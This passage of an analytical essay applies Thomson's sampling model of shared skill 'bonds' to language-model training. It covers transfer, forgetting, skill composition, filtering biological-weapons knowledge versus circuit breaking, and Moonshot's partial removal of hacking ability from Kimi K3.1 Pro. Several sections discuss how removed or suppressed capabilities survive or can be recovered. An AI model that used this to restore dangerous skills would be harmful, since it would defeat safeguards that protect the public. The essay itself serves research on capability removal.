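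Selective removal is also easy to reverse. It leaves 221 of test 4's 250 bonds in place because other skills use them, so someone could recover the skill by restoring the other 29. Restoring just 15 would raise the share of surviving tasks from 29% to 55%. If developers had spared ten other skills, only seven bonds would be missing. To make recovery harder, developers would have to remove shared bonds, which would damage the skills that use them.

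### When skills form clusters

All these figures assume that tests draw evenly from one pool. In the earlier pool with a verbal and a spatial cluster, each test uses 400 bonds from its own cluster and 100 from the other. Training on one verbal test then strengthens 68% of another verbal test's bonds but only 32% of a spatial test's, compared with 50% for both in an even pool.

If developers only needed to leave two spatial tests unchanged, they could train 260 of the 500 bonds in a verbal test, compared with 125 in an even pool. They could therefore produce high verbal scores and much lower spatial ones, even though all the tests still share some bonds.

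But clusters do not help to separate neighbouring skills. Once the other verbal test is included, only 54 of the verbal test's bonds are specific to it, slightly fewer than the 63 in an even pool. Finding software flaws to repair them and finding them to exploit them presumably rely on the same cluster. Developers might therefore be unable to improve repair while holding back exploitation, even in a model that is much better at programming than at spatial puzzles.

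### Why transfer shrinks with training

A bond that a model has already mastered cannot improve, so transfer also depends on earlier training. If developers train test 4 first, they strengthen 25% of test 2's bonds. If the model has already mastered test 1, only 90 of test 4's bonds are left to learn. About 44 of these also belong to test 2, so training test 4 strengthens only 9% of test 2's bonds. If the model has mastered tests 1, 2 and 3, only the 29 bonds specific to test 4 remain, and nothing transfers.

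Human experiments show a similar decline. In a 1991 experiment by Peter Frensch, which Taatgen modelled, people practised solving six equations in a fixed order, in a random order, or by repeating each equation many times before moving to the next. Everyone then solved the equations in the fixed order, with one equation changed. After 25 rounds of practice, the three groups performed about equally well. After 75 rounds, those who had practised the fixed order did best, followed by the random-order group.

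In Taatgen's model, the equations share many elements, so practising one equation helps with the rest, and people learn these elements early. The procedures for keeping track of the order overlap much less and take longer to learn. Learning also combines small elements into larger units, and fewer tasks can use a large, specialised unit.

Long practice on a narrow set of problems can produce skill that hardly transfers. The National Academies describe an experiment in which people solved sums that mixed letters and numbers, such as A + 2 = C. At first, each step through the alphabet added 486 milliseconds to the time they took to answer. After 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each, a step added only 45 milliseconds, probably because people remembered the answers instead of counting. When the researchers switched to ten new letters, the time per step returned almost to its original level.

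The opposite can happen if the specific parts are already well practised. In another experiment, English–German bilinguals repeated a sentence 12 times, as fast as they could, and then said its translation just as quickly. They were already fluent in the sounds of both languages, so they had only the meaning left to learn, which the two sentences share.

In the sampling model, further training on one skill may improve a capable language model's other skills less than their overlap suggests, because the model has already learned much of what the skills share. This prior learning does not limit the effects of removal in the same way, because removing a mastered bond still harms performance on every test that uses it.

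### Correlation is not transfer

When bonds are independent, the correlation between two tests equals the transfer between them in standard deviations. But a table of benchmark correlations alone may not show transfer. Thorndike and Woodworth considered inferring transfer from correlations in people, since correlating test scores is much easier than training anyone. They pointed out that inborn capacities might make two abilities correlate even if practice on one did nothing for the other.

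In language models, the scale of training can have the same effect as those inborn capacities. Two tests that share no bonds may then correlate strongly, even though training on one would not improve the other.

Thorndike and Woodworth thought that the absence of a correlation was better evidence, because it showed that improvement had not spread. But the absence of a correlation is less informative about the effects of removing a skill. Suppose two tests each draw on 100 bonds and share 50 of them, and every model has mastered those 50 equally well. If the remaining bonds vary independently, the scores do not correlate, because the shared bonds do not vary between models. Yet with additive scoring, removing the shared bonds would take away half of what each test depends on.

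In people, training one ability often does little to improve another, even when the two are strongly correlated. Scores on memory and reasoning tests correlate positively, but *Cognitive Training*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that the overall effect of training on dissimilar tasks is null. Some studies have reported that training working memory improves reasoning, though Taatgen notes that several attempts to replicate one prominent study failed. Transfer could be weak because such tests share few trainable bonds, or because their correlation comes from something that the training does not change.

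### What the model leaves out

In the sampling model, strengthening a bond never harms another skill, but real training can cause negative transfer, which the National Academies define as a decline in one task because of learning another. Anderson found that programmers who had solved a problem in Prolog tended to reuse the same method in LISP, even when a different method would have suited LISP better. In a language model, interference could also occur without any shared ability, because every answer uses the same weights. Adjusting them to improve one skill may disturb another skill that uses them differently.

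The model also has no limit on capacity. Developers can strengthen one set of bonds without weakening others, whereas a network with a fixed number of weights may have to weaken an old skill to learn a new one. Two skills could then compete for weights even if they shared no bonds. This would make it easier to improve one skill without improving the other, but harder to leave the other unchanged.

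Training order has only a limited effect. Training on test 1 leaves less to learn for test 4, but the model ends up with the same bonds whichever test comes first. In real learning, some abilities may be impossible to acquire until others have been acquired. In Taatgen's theory, early tasks also determine which larger units are available for later ones, so two learners who master the same tasks in different orders could be prepared for different new tasks.

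Skills made by combining others are even harder to represent. Two tasks might use the same bonds in different arrangements, and practice on one need not help with the other. In studies that the National Academies cite, people who learned to interpret LISP code became better at interpreting other code but not at writing it, while people who learned to write code showed the reverse. Similarly, in fine-tuning experiments by Zhao and colleagues, training on single skills did little to improve a model's ability to combine three of them.

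Finally, Thomson's model assumes that a test-taker automatically uses every relevant bond. In a series of experiments, people read about a general who captured a fortress by dividing an army into small groups. Few of them saw that the same idea could be used to treat a tumour, with several weak rays instead of one strong one, unless the experimenters hinted that the story was relevant. A language model might likewise fail a task after training because it does not use an ability it has, and it might appear to have lost a skill when it has only stopped using it.

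## What happened when one skill of a language model was trained or removed?

In Thomson's model, training one skill improves every other skill that shares its bonds and harms none. Experiments on language models have given less consistent results. Training a model on the same mathematics problems can raise or lower its programming score, depending on the training method.

### Two ways to teach the same mathematics

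In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained some copies with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions word by word. A larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each correct final answer.

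The researchers then gave every copy twelve tests. The table shows the percentage scores of the original model, the copy that learned from long, detailed solutions, and the copy that learned by reinforcement.

| Test | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
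| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
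| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning improved the model's competition mathematics by similar amounts. But its programming score rose by 11 points with reinforcement learning and fell by 8 with supervised fine-tuning. Scores on the last four tests, which need little reasoning, all rose with reinforcement learning (instruction following by less than a point) and all fell with supervised fine-tuning.

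The sampling model does not predict the difference or the losses. If learning mathematics means strengthening the bonds that mathematics uses, two copies that learn about the same amount from the same problems should show about the same transfer, which could be large or small but not negative.

Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing reasoning models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning transferred more of their mathematical gains to other tests. They measured transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. This index can mislead, so the individual scores are a better guide. A third copy, which learned from shorter solutions, gained little in mathematics and lost 6 points in programming, yet its index for other reasoning tests was 741%. Nearly all of that came from planning, where its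 score rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

### Why the same subject can transfer differently

A defender of the sampling model could reply that the two methods trained different bonds. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce every word of a solution, including its style and the way it checks steps. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, so the model can keep most of its own way of writing.

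Measurements of the models' output support this reply. Huan and colleagues compared each trained copy's next-word probabilities with the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.283 for the copy that learned from short solutions and 0.019 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, the values were 0.372 and 0.084, respectively.

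In one example, the models were asked to write a resignation email. In the fine-tuned copy's answer, 158 words or word fragments had changed rank among the original model's most likely choices, compared with 14 for the copy trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical solutions.

If this reply is right, transfer depends on the overlap between the second test and whatever the training changed, so the overlap between the two tests is not enough to predict it. Researchers would have to measure the changes separately, because the subject of the training problems does not reveal them. Otherwise they could explain any result by saying afterwards that the training must have reached different bonds.

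The results may also reflect differences other than the training method. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a follow-up with the same base model and mathematics problems from the same collection. Its learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, was 50 times higher for supervised fine-tuning than for reinforcement learning. If Huan and colleagues used similar settings, some of the damage could come from larger updates rather than from copying.

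Later studies disagree about whether skills learned by imitation transfer to other tasks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, first by imitation and then by reinforcement. The score on MATH500, which was not part of the training, rose from 13% to 55% after imitation and to 65% after reinforcement. The paper nevertheless attributes the transfer to reinforcement. The original model scored low largely because it did not give its answers in the expected format, and imitation taught it to do so.

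In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights only on logic puzzles, then gave it 32 attempts at each of a set of very hard mathematics problems. Imitating puzzle solutions raised the share of problems it solved at least once by 7 percentage points, and ordinary reinforcement learning added 6. Their complete method raised the share from 16% to 36%.

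They attribute the gain to "reasoning primitives", small steps that occur in solutions to both puzzles and mathematics problems. They trained a classifier to sort passages of the model's reasoning into nine kinds. These primitives are quite close to what Thomson meant by bonds. Finding the same kinds of step in both subjects makes overlap a plausible explanation, but doesn't show that those steps caused the improvement.

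### Forgetting

Researchers call it forgetting when training on one task makes a model worse at others. Forgetting is harder to explain with the sampling model than uneven transfer is, because no choice of shared bonds can turn an improvement on one task into a loss on another. A general factor doesn't explain it either, since competition mathematics improved while instruction following got worse, and a change in g should move both in the same direction.

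Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in answer format rather than a loss of ability. HaluEval normally asks for a yes-or-no judgement, so a model could score about 50% by guessing. The fine-tuned copy scored 2.3%, most likely because it stopped giving answers that the scoring program could recognise. The original model scored 35.7%, which suggests that it sometimes had the same problem. The large gains in planning could also be partly a change of format, since they appeared with both methods and the original score was so low.

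The fine-tuned copy may therefore have kept abilities it no longer used, a possibility Thomson's model leaves out. Developers need to know whether this has happened, because a language model that merely writes answers in the wrong form may need only clearer instructions.

How far training moved a model from where it started did not predict how much it forgot, at least by the measure Huan and colleagues used. They measured how far the model's internal activity shifted. Averaged over the tests that need little reasoning, the shift was 113.7 for the copy trained on short solutions, 38.2 for the copy trained on long solutions and 36.9 for the copy trained by reinforcement. Their average scores were 29.0, 21.1 and 53.2. The short-solution copy moved farthest but scored higher than the long-solution copy, which moved about as far as the reinforcement copy and scored less than half as high.

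Reinforcement learning also has side effects. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared it with supervised fine-tuning, skill by skill, after training on mathematics alone. Supervised fine-tuning improved a few skills sharply and pushed others below their starting level. Reinforcement learning gave a more even profile, but its gains outside mathematics were small. According to the paper, earlier work found that both methods made models worse at tasks that need no reasoning, though the decline was usually smaller with reinforcement learning.

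Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found a possible case of harm from reinforcement learning alone. They trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and another mostly on hard ones. The copy trained mostly on hard problems scored 3 to 6 points higher on all three mathematics tests, but it scored 73.1% on the HumanEval programming test, compared with 82.3% for the other copy. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twenty. The differences on the three other tests outside mathematics (−3.0, −0.4 and +3.5) could easily be due to chance.

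*When Domains Interact* (2026) trained models on one subject and then another, retested them on the first, and found that the effects depended on the order. In Thomson's model, the order would not change the end result.

To account for forgetting, the sampling model would need a measure of both overlap and interference for each pair of skills. Two skills could then share many bonds and still show no transfer, if interference elsewhere cancelled the gain from the shared bonds.

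### Which subjects gain from training on others?

Cheng and colleagues carried out the most systematic comparison between subjects. They collected problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, reading tables and simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it). They then used reinforcement learning to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Each copy was trained on 3,000 problems from one subject and tested on all six.

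Mathematics, programming and science improved even with training on another subject. Logic, simulation and table reading improved substantially only with training on the same subject. *When Domains Interact* found a similar pattern in a newer and smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's score on MATH500 rose by about 20 points whichever of four subjects it was trained on, while its performance on logic and puzzles improved mainly with training on data of the same kind.

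With additive scoring, overlap cannot easily explain such one-way transfer. If logic training improves mathematics, mathematics training should improve logic.

Conjunctive scoring explains this better, because under it extra bonds help most when a model already has nearly all the bonds a task needs. Cheng and colleagues point out that the base models probably saw a lot of mathematics, programming and science in pretraining, and much less of the other three subjects. Within mathematics and programming, training on other subjects also helped more on the easier tests than on the harder ones, as conjunctive scoring predicts.

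Logic training might raise a model's mathematics score even if the two skills share no abilities. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which some models' mathematics scores rose after training with random rewards, with rewards for wrong answers, or on a single example. Random rewards cannot teach a model algebra, so they can only change how it uses what it already knows, for instance by making it write longer solutions or state its answer clearly. Logic training could have the same effect, so a higher mathematics score afterwards is poor evidence that logic and mathematics share abilities.

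Cheng and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by training each copy until its scores levelled off, so that it would finish learning to follow the instructions. But they measured gains relative to the original model, so the gains still include any improvement from learning to follow instructions.

The failure of logic to improve may have a similar cause. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model with 7 billion weights that other researchers trained mainly on mathematics, scored 80.8% on MATH500 but only 1.0% on Zebra Puzzle, a test of working out who lives where from a list of clues. A model that Cheng and colleagues trained on all six subjects scored 77.3% on MATH500 and 39.4% on Zebra Puzzle. Zebra Puzzle gives partial credit, so even a poor attempt should usually earn some points. A score of 1.0% suggests that Open-Reasoner-Zero rarely gave an answer in the right form, and is weak evidence of how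 well it can reason through the clues.

A general factor (g) explains the nearly uniform gains on MATH500 as well as overlap does, since any training that raised g would raise mathematics scores. It does not easily explain why logic scores improved less, unless the logic tests were too hard or depended on the answer format.

### Shared topic or shared method?

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) provides a better test of overlap because it varies what two tasks have in common. Its problems can share a mathematical topic, a reasoning approach, both or neither. The researchers fine-tuned five base models on one combination of topic and approach and tested them on another, repeating the training three times with different random starting conditions. For all 40 pairs of model and target, training that shared the target's approach helped more than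 training that shared its topic.

This result is the opposite of what one would expect from appearance, since the problems on the same topic used words more similar to the target's and were also closer to it on standard measures of similarity in meaning. The result agrees with Taatgen's account of human skill, in which procedures with different subject matter can share small operations. Researchers who label questions by topic may therefore be measuring the wrong overlap.

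A general factor alone cannot explain this result. Suppose the topics are algebra and geometry, and the approaches are working backwards and dividing a problem into cases. When the target is algebra by working backwards, geometry problems solved by working backwards are better training than algebra problems solved by cases. When the target is geometry by cases, the same algebra problems are better training, because they now share the target's approach. If training worked only by raising the general factor, the set that raised it more would be better for both targets.

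This experiment supports overlap more clearly than any other training experiment here, but it covers only mathematics and a few approaches. The researchers note that accuracy on final answers does not show what changed inside the models.

### Combining skills that a model already has

A task that combines two skills is a special case of overlap, since it uses the bonds of both. If it used no other bonds, training the two skills separately would be enough to teach the task. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine basic skills it already has.

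*Select and Improve* (2026) describes that finding and reports a result in tension with it. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite number system, where each calculation uses the result of the one before. The researchers trained models with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations. A model that had first seen worked examples of two-calculation chains improved substantially, but a model that had seen only the separate calculations did not improve at all, although it could do each one.

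*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, models often solved more than 69% of single-skill problems. If the skills worked independently and a combined problem required nothing else, the models would have solved about 48% of combined problems (0.69²). In almost all cases, the gains did not reliably carry over to combined problems. The models combined skills successfully only when the skills were closely related and the models had practised both enough.

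*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but that training on individual skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

Overlap can explain this asymmetry with one extra assumption. Suppose that one skill uses a set of bonds A, another uses a set B, and the combined task uses A, B and an additional bond for passing a result from one step to the next. Practice on the combined task strengthens both A and B. Practice on the separate skills doesn't strengthen the additional bond, so the combined task still fails under conjunctive scoring, which requires every part to succeed. The two-part examples in *Select and Improve* may have trained the additional bond.

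A general factor could explain the same results equally well, if combining skills is part of general ability and drilling a single skill improves only the ability specific to that skill. To choose between these accounts, researchers could teach a model to combine one pair of skills and test it on very different pairs. Zhao and colleagues found some transfer of this kind in short texts about given topics, but this would suggest a general ability only if the same models also improved at chained calculations or computer use.

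### Removing knowledge

Developers can try to keep a model from learning something, or try to suppress the knowledge afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on knowledge relevant to biological weapons, measured with a public set of questions that are harmless in themselves.

To prevent learning, the researchers filtered the training text and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their strongest filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of specialist words, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a second program in the final stage to keep documents that were harmless in context. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), so filtering did not reduce the amount of training.

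On the original multiple-choice test of the removed knowledge, always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a separate version that did not show the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

Some of the other tests covered a related subject, high-school and college biology. The rest were unrelated and covered 53 other academic subjects, physical common sense, everyday situations and understanding long passages. Filtering had only minor effects on these tests as a group, with no apparent loss outside biology.

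If skills drew evenly on one pool, removing so much of one skill would have damaged all the others. The result fits the sampling model only if most of the removed knowledge consisted of specific bonds, or if the model could learn the shared bonds from the remaining text. Both are plausible for facts, because answering a question about one virus may require a fact that no other test uses, while the general biology behind it appears in thousands of ordinary documents.

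The models were also quite weak, because the researchers stopped training when they scored about 50% on the public weapons-related test. They could not answer advanced biology questions, so they had little knowledge of the subject to lose. Filtering a much more capable model might reveal damage that this experiment could not.

To suppress dangerous knowledge after training, the researchers used circuit breaking on a model trained on unfiltered text. This technique trains small additions to the model to preserve its internal activity on harmless text and to redirect its activity on dangerous text so that it no longer carries the same information. Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering on the ordinary tests, doing slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the options were not shown together. Both methods had similarly small effects on other abilities.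 But because circuit breaking trains the model to preserve its other activity, its small side effect does not show that the skills shared little to begin with.

The two methods differed on an open-book test. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models now did well. They lacked the facts but could still read about the subject and apply what they read. The models with circuit breaking often failed even though the summary contained the answer.

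Filtering had therefore removed facts, while circuit breaking had impaired the skill of using them. An ordinary test cannot distinguish the two, since the model gives wrong answers in both cases. The difference matters to developers because many models can search the web for missing facts. People can often recover abilities that developers suppressed after training, but O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge filtered out before training was much harder to restore.

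Spearman's theory explains the filtering results as well as Thomson's does. Removing facts that only one test needs would lower that test's specific factor without changing g. The open-book scores also fit Spearman's theory, since the general ability to understand a passage remained. A loss that spread to some related skills but not others would have been better evidence for overlap.

### Removing a skill: Kimi K3.1 Pro

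Hacking depends on facts about software, but it is largely a skill, and much of it is ordinary programming. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit this skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion weights that it planned to release for anyone to download. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity-related data from the training text and reinforcement learning tasks but kept general programming.

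Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, that version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the released model kept 48 of the 57 points that the version without the cuts gained.

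These percentages somewhat understate the effect of the cuts because a model had three attempts at each task (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate on a single attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%, which is still far above the 13% that the same calculation gives for Kimi K3.

Under conjunctive scoring, selective removal should work best on complicated tasks like these, but after Moonshot's cuts the model still solved 89% as many tasks as the other version (81/90.5). If each task needed 20 bonds, the cuts removed only about 0.6% of the bonds. Either hacking has very few bonds of its own, the cuts missed most of them, or the model could often solve a task in another way.

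Shared programming skill is the obvious explanation for what remained. Exploiting a flaw and repairing it both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and testing one idea after another. Moonshot could not remove those abilities without making the model a worse programmer.

But programming skill in general does not explain K3.1 Pro's large improvement in hacking over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3 scored 55.95% and K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on the company's own test of long programming tasks. Programming thus rose by about 5 points while hacking rose by 48, even with the security data removed. Outside tests also found that K3 was weak at hacking for its time. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for K3, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American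 models.

Small improvements can have large effects on long tasks. If an attack has 20 steps and any mistake makes it fail, raising the reliability of each step from 94.7% to 99.0% raises the success rate from 33% to 81%. But long programming tasks should benefit in the same way, unless the model was failing them for other reasons. If shared abilities explain the improvement, they are probably narrower than programming as a whole.

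The main alternative explanation is that the skill was not completely removed. Maier reports that Moonshot traced the hacking skill to security material in its general training text and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Ordinary bug reports and code reviews also contain information about security, which a filter could easily miss. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so it probably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining.

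One problem with this explanation is that the data Moonshot identified and removed made a difference of only 9.5 points. The leftover data was presumably less relevant, yet it would have to account for most of the other 48. That could happen if a small amount of security data teaches most of the skill and further examples add little. But Moonshot also used reinforcement learning to train the new model on hundreds of other kinds of task, which could have improved its persistence and its use of software tools. These shared abilities seem likely to explain at least part of the gain.

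A general factor (g) would explain the Kimi results as well as overlapping skills would. Broad training would raise g, which would raise the hacking score, and removing security data would lower only the part of that score specific to hacking. The three hacking scores and two programming scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The contrast with *Deep Ignorance* suggests that skills are harder to filter out than facts. Specialist facts tend to appear in documents with recognisable words, whereas a model can practise a skill on texts and tasks about something else. But the timing also differed, since O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text from the beginning and Moonshot made its cuts after K3 existed.

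Developers could test these explanations by training several versions of the model from scratch, each with a stricter filter, and measuring both hacking and ordinary programming ability. If hacking ability keeps falling while programming ability stays the same, the earlier filters missed material specific to hacking. If hacking ability levels off and then falls further only when programming ability does too, the remaining hacking ability depends on skills that programming also uses.
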